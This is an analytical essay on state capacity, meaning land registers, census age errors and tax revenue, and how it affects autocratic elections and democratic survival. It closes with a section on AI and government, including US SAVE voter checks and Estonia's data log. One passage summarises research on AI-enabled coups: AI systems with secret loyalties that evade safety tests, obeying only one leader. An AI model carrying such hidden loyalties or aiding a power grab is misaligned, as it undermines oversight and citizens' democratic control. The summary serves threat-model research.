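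Land registers allow comparisons over a longer period. In *Mapping the State*, Nistotskaya, D'Arcy and Ellis (2019) proposed them as a measure of infrastructural power, and D'Arcy and colleagues scored 159 countries for every year from 1000 to 2015. A country with no state-run land register, or cadastre, scores 0. Otherwise its score is the share of its territory that the cadastre covers, multiplied by 0.75 if the cadastre has only written descriptions and no maps. A written register of half the country therefore scores 0.375. Scores can fall as well as rise. The Ottoman Empire, for example, gave up its land registers around 1600 and brought them back only in 1858.

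This index gives no points for protecting property without describing each parcel, as England did through courts and registers of deeds. It also cannot show whether a government was free to tax the property it had registered, and French governments seem not to have had that freedom.

*The Art of Counting the Governed* (Lee and Zhang, 2013) uses errors in the ages recorded in censuses to gauge how much people deal with the state. Those who deal with it often tend to know their exact age, because they need it to enrol in school, vote or draw benefits. Others guess, and tend to choose ages ending in 0 or 5. If everyone knew their age, about a tenth of the population would report each final digit, once researchers adjust for deaths, which make older ages rarer. Suppose that 20 per cent report an age ending in 0, 16 per cent one ending in 5, and 8 per cent each of the other eight digits. The first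 two groups are too large by 10 and 6 points, so at least 16 per cent of people have given a wrong age. On this scale, Switzerland's 2000 census scored 0.2 and Sierra Leone's 2004 census scored 22.1.

The age errors measure how much contact people have with the state, whether or not they obey it. Lee and Zhang mention Italy, where people evade many rules but can hardly ignore them. Countries that register more births also have fewer age errors, even after allowing for income, which suggests that the measure works. But other things can affect the errors too, such as charities teaching people to count or lazy census-takers inventing ages. The measure also doesn't show who holds power. China in 1982 and Rwanda in 1991 had two of the best results relative to income, and neither country had competitive national elections at the time.

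Seeberg (2015), in *The Power to Control*, compared autocracies by the usual measure of state capacity, tax revenue as a share of the economy. The average was about 15 per cent. Oil states appear at both ends of the range, with Kuwait near the bottom for the 1960s to 1980s and Saudi Arabia and Libya at the top for the 1970s and 1980s. The measure may therefore partly reflect how governments record oil income. Data are also missing for Russia, Cuba and several other current or former communist countries. Seeberg adds that the measure does not show how firmly the ruler controls the officials who collect the money.

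Good records and high taxes are related but separate. Vom Hau, Peres-Cajías and Soifer compared countries in *No taxation without informational foundation* and found that information capacity helps states develop the capacity to tax. *Becoming Legible to the State* (Okunogbe 2025) concludes that identifying taxpayers is not enough unless the government also enforces payment.

### Does democratisation build capacity?

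Brambor and colleagues compared their index with political changes since the 1790s. States gathered more information as they gave more people the vote, but not as political competition increased. These two parts of democratisation do not always occur together, since a one-party state can give every adult a vote and allow no opposition. Rulers do not seem to need to fear losing an election before they improve their statistics.

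The link with voting rights is a correlation with several possible explanations. Extending the vote may have led to more record-keeping, since officials need lists of voters, and new voters may demand schools and pensions, which also need records. Industrial growth or war could also have led governments to extend the vote and count people more carefully. In some places, people outside government wanted the figures. Many supporters of the early British census distrusted the government and hoped that statistics would guard against corruption. Americans held their first census in 1790 to divide seats in Congress fairly.

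Brambor and colleagues contrast their result with research on taxation, which points to a different relationship with democracy. Findings about one kind of capacity are therefore a poor guide to another. Citizens might, for example, welcome a census that gives their region more seats but resist a land survey that will be used to tax them.

### Elections that autocrats survive

Multiparty elections have helped some autocrats stay in power and helped bring down others. In their introduction to a collection of studies on the subject, Croissant and Hellmann (2018) suggest that state capacity may explain the difference.

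Seeberg tested this idea on authoritarian regimes from 1960 to 2006. Elections were associated with more stable rule where tax revenue was high and with regime breakdown where it was low. Military spending and the number of soldiers made no clear difference. The incumbents in this study are national ruling groups.

Singapore, which the People's Action Party has governed since independence, shows how administration can help an incumbent party without open fraud. In 1997 officials began counting votes locally instead of centrally, so the party could see which precincts had supported it, though individual ballots remained secret. The prime minister promised to distribute public resources, such as improvements to public housing, according to that support.

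Seeberg mostly compared each country with itself over time, which keeps lasting differences between countries, such as their colonial history, from distorting the results. But this method also drops every country whose regime never broke down, because the outcome never changes there. These estimates therefore exclude Singapore, one of the clearest examples of the theory.

In *How State Capacity Helps Autocrats Win Elections*, Seeberg (2019) examined multiparty elections in autocracies from 1946 to 2017, measuring state capacity by how much of the territory the state controlled. Rulers with more control were more likely to win by very large margins. Their elections had more biased media and more restrictions on domestic observers, but less violence. Rulers with reliable local agents can apparently tilt an election early and quietly, and have less need to use violence at polling stations. Territorial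 control depends on police and soldiers as well as clerks, so this measure covers more than administrative capacity.

### Weak states, short-lived openings

Van Ham and Seim (2017) studied 460 elections in 110 authoritarian regimes between 1974 and 2012 and found that incumbents lost more often in weaker states, as we would expect if capacity helps autocrats to win. But once an incumbent had lost, democratic change was more likely in stronger states. They argue that a new government will struggle to sustain reform if it cannot carry out its policies or provide services.

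The two effects can cancel out. In an invented example, incumbents in weak states lose 30 per cent of elections, and a fifth of those defeats lead to democratic change. Incumbents in strong states lose only 10 per cent, but three-fifths of those defeats lead to change. In both groups, 6 per cent of elections bring democratic change, so a researcher who looked only at the final outcome would conclude that capacity made no difference.

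The second half of the finding is less certain than the first because it depends on the few strong states whose rulers lost. An opposition that beats a capable incumbent is probably unusually popular or well organised, which might explain the later reforms just as well as the quality of the state does.

Kräuchi and Lührmann (2017), in *Elections and Democratization*, warn that foreign donors may prolong an autocracy if they strengthen the state before the opposition has won. They name Russia, Singapore and Malaysia as countries where incumbents had used state capacity to stay in office. Malaysia's ruling coalition lost power in 2018, for the first time since independence, so state capacity makes defeat less likely but does not prevent it.

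A single score for a whole country can also hide who benefits within it. In Egypt under President Hosni Mubarak, public services helped the ruling National Democratic Party in the cities, where its organisation was fairly strong. Koehler (2018), in *State and regime capacity in authoritarian elections*, found that in rural constituencies, where the party was weak, the same services strengthened local elites, who often stood against its official candidates and won. These elites took the credit for services that the national ruler had paid for. Mubarak's own position was in less danger than this suggests, because many of the winners joined the ruling party's bloc in parliament after the election.

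### Why capacity also protects democracies

Other studies examine why some democracies collapse and others last. Andersen and Doucette (2020), in *State First?*, used data covering 1789 to 2015 from V-Dem, a research project that asks thousands of experts to rate countries' institutions. They separated two features of a state: whether its officials apply the law rigorously and impartially, and how much of its territory it controls.

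The table gives their estimates of how a democracy's annual risk of breaking down changes when each score rises from the bottom of its scale to the top.

| Feature of the state | Score when the country first became democratic | Change in the score since then |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial administration | −5.9 points | −18.2 points |
| Control of territory | −2.9 points (n.s.) | +0.2 points (n.s.) |

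*n.s. = not statistically significant.*

A difference of a fifth of the scale at the first transition goes with a yearly risk about 1.2 points lower, which adds up over decades. This comparison is more realistic than one between the two ends of the scale, because no country moves that far at once. The results held when Andersen and Doucette left out each region in turn and when they used a different definition of democracy.

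One argument is that parties can accept losing more easily if they trust officials to treat them fairly when their opponents govern. A party has more reason to cancel an election or call in the army if it expects its supporters to lose their pensions and permits after a defeat.

Kelemen and Knutsen (2026), in *State Institutions at the Forefront of Democratic Resilience*, summarise a study that distinguished democratic breakdowns led by an elected incumbent from those led by outsiders, such as officers who stage a coup. The study measured administrative capacity by merit-based hiring, impartiality, low corruption and predictable law enforcement. Higher administrative capacity made breakdowns led by incumbents less likely, but not those led by outsiders. Military strength and control of territory did not make either kind less likely.

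This pattern makes sense if officials matter because an incumbent needs their help. A prime minister who wants to ruin an opposition newspaper might order the tax office to audit it, whereas a general planning a coup does not need tax inspectors. Inspectors who were hired by examination and are hard to fire can ask for legal grounds for the audit, while those who owe their jobs to the prime minister have good reason to obey.

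The results for autocracies and democracies conflict less than they appear to, because the researchers measured different things. Seeberg preferred tax revenue to ratings of government quality partly because such ratings may reflect how independent officials are of the ruler. Andersen and Doucette chose a rating of impartiality because they wanted to measure something close to that independence. A tax office can collect a lot of money whether or not its officials are independent. Hanson's distinction between competent and rule-bound administration, which helped explain the dispute over election fraud, applies here too.

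Survival also means different things across the studies. When an autocracy survives, the ruling group usually keeps power, whereas a democracy survives when its leaders can lose an election and hand over office. An impartial administration may therefore preserve a democracy by making its current president or prime minister easier to replace.

### Should the state come first?

These findings bear on an old argument that countries should build a strong state before they become democratic. D'Arcy and Nistotskaya (2015), in *State First, Then Democracy*, start from the premise that people want public services but would rather let others pay for them. A state can overcome this only if it can see who is not paying and punish them. Few people will vote to be monitored, so an elected government finds it hard to build this ability from scratch. A state that democratises early may therefore get stuck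 in a cycle where it enforces taxes badly, people evade them, and poor services give people even less reason to pay.

D'Arcy and Nistotskaya compare Sweden, where officials recorded peasants' land from the sixteenth century, with Greece, which had no property register when the OECD examined its tax system in 2001. To test the argument more widely, they gave 78 democracies up to one point for each year they had a cadastre, an official land register, before becoming democratic. Sweden scored 335, with half a point for each of 98 years and a full point for each of the next 286. Greece scored 37 and Senegal 0.

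Countries with higher scores have more effective governments, less corruption and better public services today, after allowing for economic development and their experience of democracy. A score one standard deviation higher goes with about 11 more points on the OECD's international school tests. The comparison does not cover how long rulers or regimes last.

The study also leaves out the cases that would count most against the advice to build the state first. Its sample includes only countries that had been democratic for at least ten years by 2012. China had comprehensive land records by the year 1000, earlier than any other country in the cadastre index, but is excluded because it never became a democracy. The study can suggest that democracies with older cadastres are better governed, but not that a government that builds a strong state will later accept democracy.

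Evidence on economic growth is less favourable to the state-first argument. PRIO's *Democracy Works, Even in Weak States* reports no sign, in tests on about 180 countries from 1789 to 2019, that democratising before building the state harms growth. These tests do not cover the stability of democracy. Andersen and Doucette's results on stability support only part of the argument, since democracies lasted longer if they began with impartial officials, but not clearly if they began with firm control of their territory.

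### Which way the causes run

Low capacity may be a symptom of a failing regime. When an autocracy is close to collapse, strikes and capital flight reduce tax revenue, and officials may stop working hard for a ruler they expect to fall. Seeberg averages capacity over five years, which reduces this problem if the crisis is short but not if the decline is slow.

Rulers can also choose whether to hold elections. Malaysia's government suspended parliament after the 1969 election. If rulers with full treasuries hold elections when they feel safe, and poorer ones hold them only under pressure from protesters or donors, elections will appear to stabilise capable autocracies even if they have no effect. A researcher could rule this out by finding a factor that changed whether a country held elections without otherwise affecting the ruler's security, but Seeberg could not think of one.

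In democracies, a decline in impartiality may be the first stage of a breakdown. A president who plans to stay in office indefinitely has good reason to start by filling the civil service with loyalists. The yearly figures would then show impartiality falling before democracy does, although the president's plan caused both. The first column of the table is better evidence than the second, because a country's score when it first became democratic cannot be the result of a power grab 20 years later.

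Something else could still have produced both impartial officials and a lasting democracy, such as a society with few deep divisions. Andersen and Doucette tried to address this by predicting how impartial a country's officials would be from how families passed on land before industrialisation. The results were similar. This method works only if inheritance customs affected democracy through the civil service alone, but they also influenced how equally people owned land, which may itself matter for democracy.

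Hindsight can also bias expert ratings of the distant past. Someone who rates the German civil service of 1919 knows that Hitler took power in 1933 and would find it hard to ignore that completely. The indices of censuses and cadastres are less exposed to this problem because they rest mostly on dated records. However, a register gets the same score on them whether its keepers obey the law or the ruler.

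## How AI could change who gains from administrative capacity

Cross-country studies suggest that impartial officials protect democracies partly because an elected leader can do little without their help. AI could reduce that dependence by doing work that leaders now need officials for. It could also do work for the auditors, journalists and opposition parties who check those leaders, so it is unclear which side would gain more.

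### What staff made difficult

Most earlier systems needed thousands of people to run them, and those people could leak, delay or refuse. Officials in Bihar lobbied until the state cancelled a payment reform. Venezuelan poll workers read out results that their government later contradicted. In April 2025 an IT employee of the National Labor Relations Board, a US agency that handles disputes between employers and unions, alleged to Congress that staff from DOGE, President Donald Trump's cost-cutting programme, had unlawfully entered the board's case files. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, then reviewed which systems the DOGE team could use. Software doing the same job would not have reported this to Congress unless someone had designed it to.

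Officials can use the same discretion to refuse improper orders or to steal. Field assistants in Andhra Pradesh, for example, used theirs to claim wages for people who had not worked. Replacing such officials with software could therefore reduce theft but also remove a check on national rulers.

Staff time also limited how many people a government could examine individually. Police can follow a few dozen suspected organisers but not everyone with a grievance, which is one reason Chinese police bought facial recognition. Oversight bodies faced the same limit. Brazil's federal comptroller, for example, could audit only a sample of towns.

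### A voter roll and a pile of tally sheets

Suppose a clerk needs five minutes to compare one voter's entry with other records. India's roll has about 960 million entries, so checking them all would take 80 million hours, or 40,000 staff-years of 2,000 hours each. Venezuela's voting machines produced 30,026 tally sheets in 2024. If a volunteer needs ten minutes to check each sheet, checking them all would take about 5,000 hours, or two and a half staff-years.

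The table adds two more assumptions, a wage of 5 dollars an hour and software that costs one cent per item.

| Task | Staff time | Cost by hand | Cost with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 960 million voter entries | 80 million hours | $400 million | $9.6 million |
| 30,026 tally sheets | 5,004 hours | $25,000 | $300 |

Software makes both tasks much cheaper, but it makes more practical difference to checking the voter roll. An opposition party could already check the tally sheets, since 500 volunteers would finish in about ten hours. A government that could afford to check the roll by hand only once in many years could now check it monthly for less than a third of the cost of one manual check.

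A large opposition party could also afford 9.6 million dollars, but it would need a copy of the roll that software can read, as well as death records and old rolls to compare it with. In August 2025 the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi said that a Congress team had spent six months going through one constituency's roll on paper, and demanded digital copies. Access to records matters more once review is cheap, because a party that could not afford to review them all lost little by not having them. The government usually controls that access. Venezuela's opposition struggled to collect its tally sheets even with a legal right to them.

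Cheaper checks also lead to more mistakes, because governments can check more records. If software wrongly flags one voter in a thousand, a full check of India's roll would wrongly flag 960,000 people. Giving each of them a half-hour hearing would take 240 staff-years. If a government funds the checks but not the hearings, voters suffer for the mistakes, as happened in West Bengal. A misread tally sheet does less harm, because anyone with the scan can reread it.

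### The argument that AI favours those in office

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, apply Acemoglu and Robinson's narrow corridor to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches highly skilled people across a wide range of mental tasks. They argue that AGI could push a country out of the corridor in either direction, by giving the state far more power to watch and control people or by giving private groups so much power that the state could no longer govern them.

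Much of Bullock and colleagues' argument concerns discretion, an official's freedom to judge a case. Earlier research recommended letting AI decide alone only where cases are simple and repetitive. AGI could judge complicated cases too, and do it faster and more cheaply, so governments would have a strong reason to use it for most of their work. Agencies would then come to resemble what scholars call system-level bureaucracies, in which software handles cases centrally and few officials deal with the public. Bullock and colleagues expect very few people to make the decisions in such a system unless a government deliberately gives others a say in how it works.

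The gains from AI would probably go to national rulers and the heads of agencies. Local office-holders and programme officials would lose influence, as French local authorities did when a formula began to set land values.

Cheaper monitoring could also change how a law works in practice. In 2022 Tesla had to recall driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Human drivers often do the same, and police officers can choose to ignore it, but the software made every case visible to the regulator. Bullock and colleagues worry that punishing every minor offence would be oppressive. A government with a record of everyone's minor offences could also prosecute only its critics.

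In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider the most extreme case, in which someone uses AI to seize power. Seizing power today requires the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, but a leader could replace them with AI systems that obey only that leader. Developers could also build secret loyalties into AI systems that safety tests miss, or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves. These methods could help a president who refuses to leave office, but they could equally help a general or the head of an AI company remove the president.

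Proposed remedies include rules that stop AI systems from helping with a coup, checks for hidden loyalties in those systems, and buying critical systems from several independent suppliers. If the rules worked, software might refuse unlawful orders more reliably than officials, who can be swayed by threats to their families or offers of promotion. But whoever controls the software could still try to change the rules.

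*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a slower danger. States serve people's interests partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI took over more of these roles, citizens could still vote, but governments would have less reason to listen to them, reversing the bargain Tilly described.

Oil states offer a partial comparison. Many are autocracies, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Democracy can therefore survive when a state gets income from sources other than taxpayers, if parliament and the courts are already strong. But Norway's government still depends on human officials and soldiers, and Kulveit and co-authors worry that AI could end that dependence too.

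### Are governments too slow for this?

Pahlka (2024), in *AI meets the cascade of rigidity*, gives reasons to expect that governments will use AI too little. US law lets federal technology teams choose the relevant security measures from a list of about 300, but managers often insist on all of them because nobody who signs the approval wants to be blamed for leaving one out. Pahlka feared that officials would apply President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI in the same way. Read literally, the safeguards that followed from the order could have let people opt out of the handwriting readers that the postal service has used since the 1960s.

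Even good software achieves little if nobody acts on its output. Bullock and colleagues cite a trial in which a program flagged firms as fraudulent, and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. The tax department still followed up slowly and inconsistently because it had no procedure for handling these reports.

Procedural rules slow a government only while its leaders feel bound by them. In March 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to help states check voters' citizenship. A new system for doing this was running in less than two months, and a federal judge later ruled that the agencies had skipped the public notice the law required.

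### The argument that AI helps those who check them

In Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that AI strengthens whoever uses it, whether a judge, a legislator or a government agency. They want people to use it in ways that spread power out. They worry less about an independent judge choosing an AI tool than about one company's product coming to dominate the courts.

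Legislatures may have the most to gain, because they usually have far fewer staff than the ministries they oversee. Schneier and Sanders report that a fifth of US state legislative staff said they used AI and another 40 per cent were considering it. A legislator could use AI to turn a principle into legal language without relying on a lobbyist, or to make sense of thousands of letters from constituents. But if party leaders decide what the software writes, members give them more power.

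Journalists and campaigners can also use software to read records in bulk. In 2016 Brazilian volunteers started Serenata de Amor, a project whose software searched the expense claims of members of congress and posted suspicious ones online. There were far too many receipts for a newspaper's reporters to read. The project was possible because the lower house published the claims.

The argument's main weakness is its dependence on published records. A tax office can demand a citizen's bank records, but citizens usually have no right to see the office's internal files. If AI makes both sides equally good at reading records, the side with access to more of them still gains more. An opposition party may therefore benefit where disclosure laws are strong but gain almost nothing where they are weak.

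People who want to hide something can use AI too. Bullock and colleagues expect a "legibility arms race" in which some people use AI to build complicated financial structures or invent identities, while governments use it to see through them. They are writing about citizens and private groups, but a minister could use the same methods to hide a bribe from an auditor. And detecting wrongdoing doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it, as Venezuela's opposition found after it proved who won the election.

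### Pooling federal data in the United States

US federal agencies have long kept separate files on the same people, partly by design. In the 1960s officials proposed a computerised national data centre that would combine them. Public outcry led to congressional hearings and eventually to the Privacy Act of 1974, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026). The act restricts what one agency may tell another. When Congress amended it in 1988, it specified that the amendment did not authorise a national data bank.

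Two of Trump's orders in March 2025 worked against this separation. The White House's *Executive Order 14243* (2025) promotes data sharing between agencies to reduce duplication and detect fraud, and also covers records the states hold. In *President Donald J. Trump Eliminates Information Silos* (2025), the White House promises federal access to data from all state programmes that receive federal money. In *Data Silos, Dossiers, and Surveillance*, a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union, Venzke (2025) accepts that sharing can bring benefits but warns of surveillance, misuse and security breaches.

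The other order changed SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements), a system Congress created in 1986 to check the immigration status of people applying for benefits. According to *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., SAVE used to search mainly immigration records, one person at a time. It usually could not confirm the citizenship of people born in the United States.

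Since May 2025 a state has been able to upload to SAVE a list of voters with their birth dates and full or partial Social Security numbers. SAVE first compares the list with Social Security records. If those records do not show that someone is a living citizen, SAVE searches 16 more federal systems, provided an immigration number is available. Analysts then review the unresolved cases by hand, according to the government's request to the Supreme Court, *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court* (Sauer, 2026). If they cannot confirm citizenship, the state should ask the voter for proof.

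None of these steps requires AI, but the new system shows how the number of checks can rise when checking becomes easier. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that SAVE handled more than 205 million checks in 2025, including checks on applicants for benefits, up from 25 million in 2024.

### What the citizenship checks found

By 22 June 2026, 25 states had run more than 68 million voter registrations through the SAVE system. The Department of Homeland Security's *Alien Voter Registration Summary* (2026) says that this identified over 400,000 dead voters and over 28,000 non-citizens who had registered illegally. The non-citizen figure, about four in every 10,000 registrations, is open to doubt because Sauer, the government's own lawyer, told the Supreme Court that SAVE never reports that someone is not a citizen, only that it cannot confirm their citizenship.

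Texas flagged 2,724 "potential noncitizens", and county officials later confirmed that at least 578 of them (21 per cent) were citizens. The true share could be higher, because some of the others may be citizens who never sent proof. These state figures appear in *Supreme Court revives DHS use of flawed immigration database for voter purges* (Knutson, 2026), an article for Democracy Docket, a news site that strongly opposes the checks.

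Most of the known errors arise because immigrants often get a Social Security number before they become citizens, and nobody requires them to update the record afterwards. Anthony Nel, who was born in South Africa, became a citizen as a teenager when his parents did. Texas removed him from the voter roll for not answering a letter in time, according to NPR's *Federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters is unlawful* (2026). The D.C. Circuit describes a voter in Virginia who tried and failed to correct a Social Security record before the 2025 elections.

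The checks have found little illegal voting. PolitiFact reports that Utah examined its 2 million voters and confirmed one non-citizen, who had never voted. Louisiana, which has 2.9 million voters, found 79 likely non-citizens who had voted at least once since the 1980s. The system found about 14 times as many dead voters as alleged non-citizens, so removing dead voters is a better argument for using it.

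Being wrongly flagged can also have consequences beyond the voter roll. The Washington Times (2026) reported that DHS had sent more than 20,000 names to its own investigators by March 2026, and that the agency running SAVE had lowered its assessment of the system's accuracy.

### Who controls American voter records?

Some state officials, as well as the national incumbent, wanted the new version of SAVE. Florida, Texas and three other states had sued the federal government because the old version could not handle most of their requests. The new version therefore strengthened state officials who wanted to remove voters, as well as the president who had made non-citizen voting a national issue. It has flagged too few people to change any but the closest elections.

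The courts have disagreed about whether SAVE may keep running. In June 2026 the District Court set aside the new version, holding that it broke privacy and Social Security law. A Florida court then ordered DHS to restore parts of it for four states, under an earlier settlement. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the June ruling, but the Supreme Court suspended it on 25 September in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), with three justices dissenting. The system can therefore operate while the appeal continues.

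The Justice Department has had less success in getting complete voter rolls for itself. *Trump is building a national voter registry, threatening state control of elections* (Knutson, 2026) reports that at least 18 Republican-led states handed over data in some form. The department sued 30 other states and Washington, D.C., and by mid-October it had lost all 26 cases that district judges had decided. ProPublica's *How Judges Eviscerated Trump's DOJ Voter Data Lawsuits* (2026) reports that Republican presidents had appointed 12 of the 26 judges, and that Trump appointed eight of those 12. In most cases the department relied on a 1960 civil rights law, which judges ruled covered the forms voters submit but not the lists states compile from them.

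The US states benefited because no federal body owned the voter rolls. India's national commission could run its flagging software on one state's roll after another, whereas the US government had to persuade or sue each state. The US government may come to need the state rolls less, because a later order directs federal agencies to compile "State Citizenship Lists" of adult citizens, though the Supreme Court notes that states do not have to use them.

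### Tax offices, health insurance and auditors

Automated tax enforcement can fall hardest on people with simple records. The US tax agency uses software to start audits of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment for low-paid workers, because fixed rules can check their returns. Bullock and colleagues say that this contributes to high audit rates among claimants, particularly Black single mothers. Rich people's returns are too complicated for such software. More capable AI could also read those returns and reduce the imbalance, if the government wanted to use it that way. Wealthy taxpayers might resist, as Brazilian property owners seem to have resisted accurate registers.

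In health insurance, the purpose officials choose for AI may matter more than the software. Schneier and Sanders describe a new programme in Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, that pays companies to use AI to reject treatments considered wasteful. The trial covers six states, and a human clinician must review each refusal. The same tools could instead speed up approval of necessary treatment. In both cases, officials can affect every patient in the programme at once by changing the instructions, without having to persuade thousands of clerks.

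Auditors have begun to examine whole sets of records instead of samples. Brazil's comptroller and its federal audit court use a program called Alice, which scans notices of public tenders and flags possible irregularities. Auditors can then intervene before anyone signs a contract, whereas the lottery audits came too late for that. Alice also covers purchases by federal agencies, so it can help to check national programme officials, whom the lottery audits of mayors did not cover. Auditors still have to investigate what the program flags, and it can check only what agencies put in their documents.

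In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as a minister and said it would take over decisions on public tenders and free them of corruption. Diella was not independent of the government, whose own technology agency had developed it. Even if Diella removes officials' opportunities to take bribes, the national incumbent could still control how it evaluates bids.

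### Estonia's record of who looked

Estonia lets residents check how officials use their data. Its agencies keep separate databases and exchange information through a network called X-Road, which records each request. Since 2017 residents have been able to sign in to the government's website with their digital ID and use the Data Tracker, which lists organisations that have looked up their data and when. Anyone who sees a strange entry can ask the organisation to explain it or complain to the data protection authority. Estonia has fined police officers and other officials for looking people up without a work reason.

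The log makes snooping riskier for an individual official, such as a policeman curious about a neighbour. It offers less protection against a national ruler who orders a search that the law allows. It also covers only the databases that have joined the service, and some police searches stay hidden so that suspects do not learn of an investigation.

Automated searches would make it harder to detect abuse from the log. A resident can notice that a tax inspector looked up their record for no clear reason, but a program that reads the whole population register every night leaves the same entry in everyone's log. An auditor would need to know what the program searched for, whom it selected and what officials then did to them. A log like Estonia's could record this too, but residents see only their own entries, and only someone with access to everyone's could tell whether the program had singled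 out the government's opponents.
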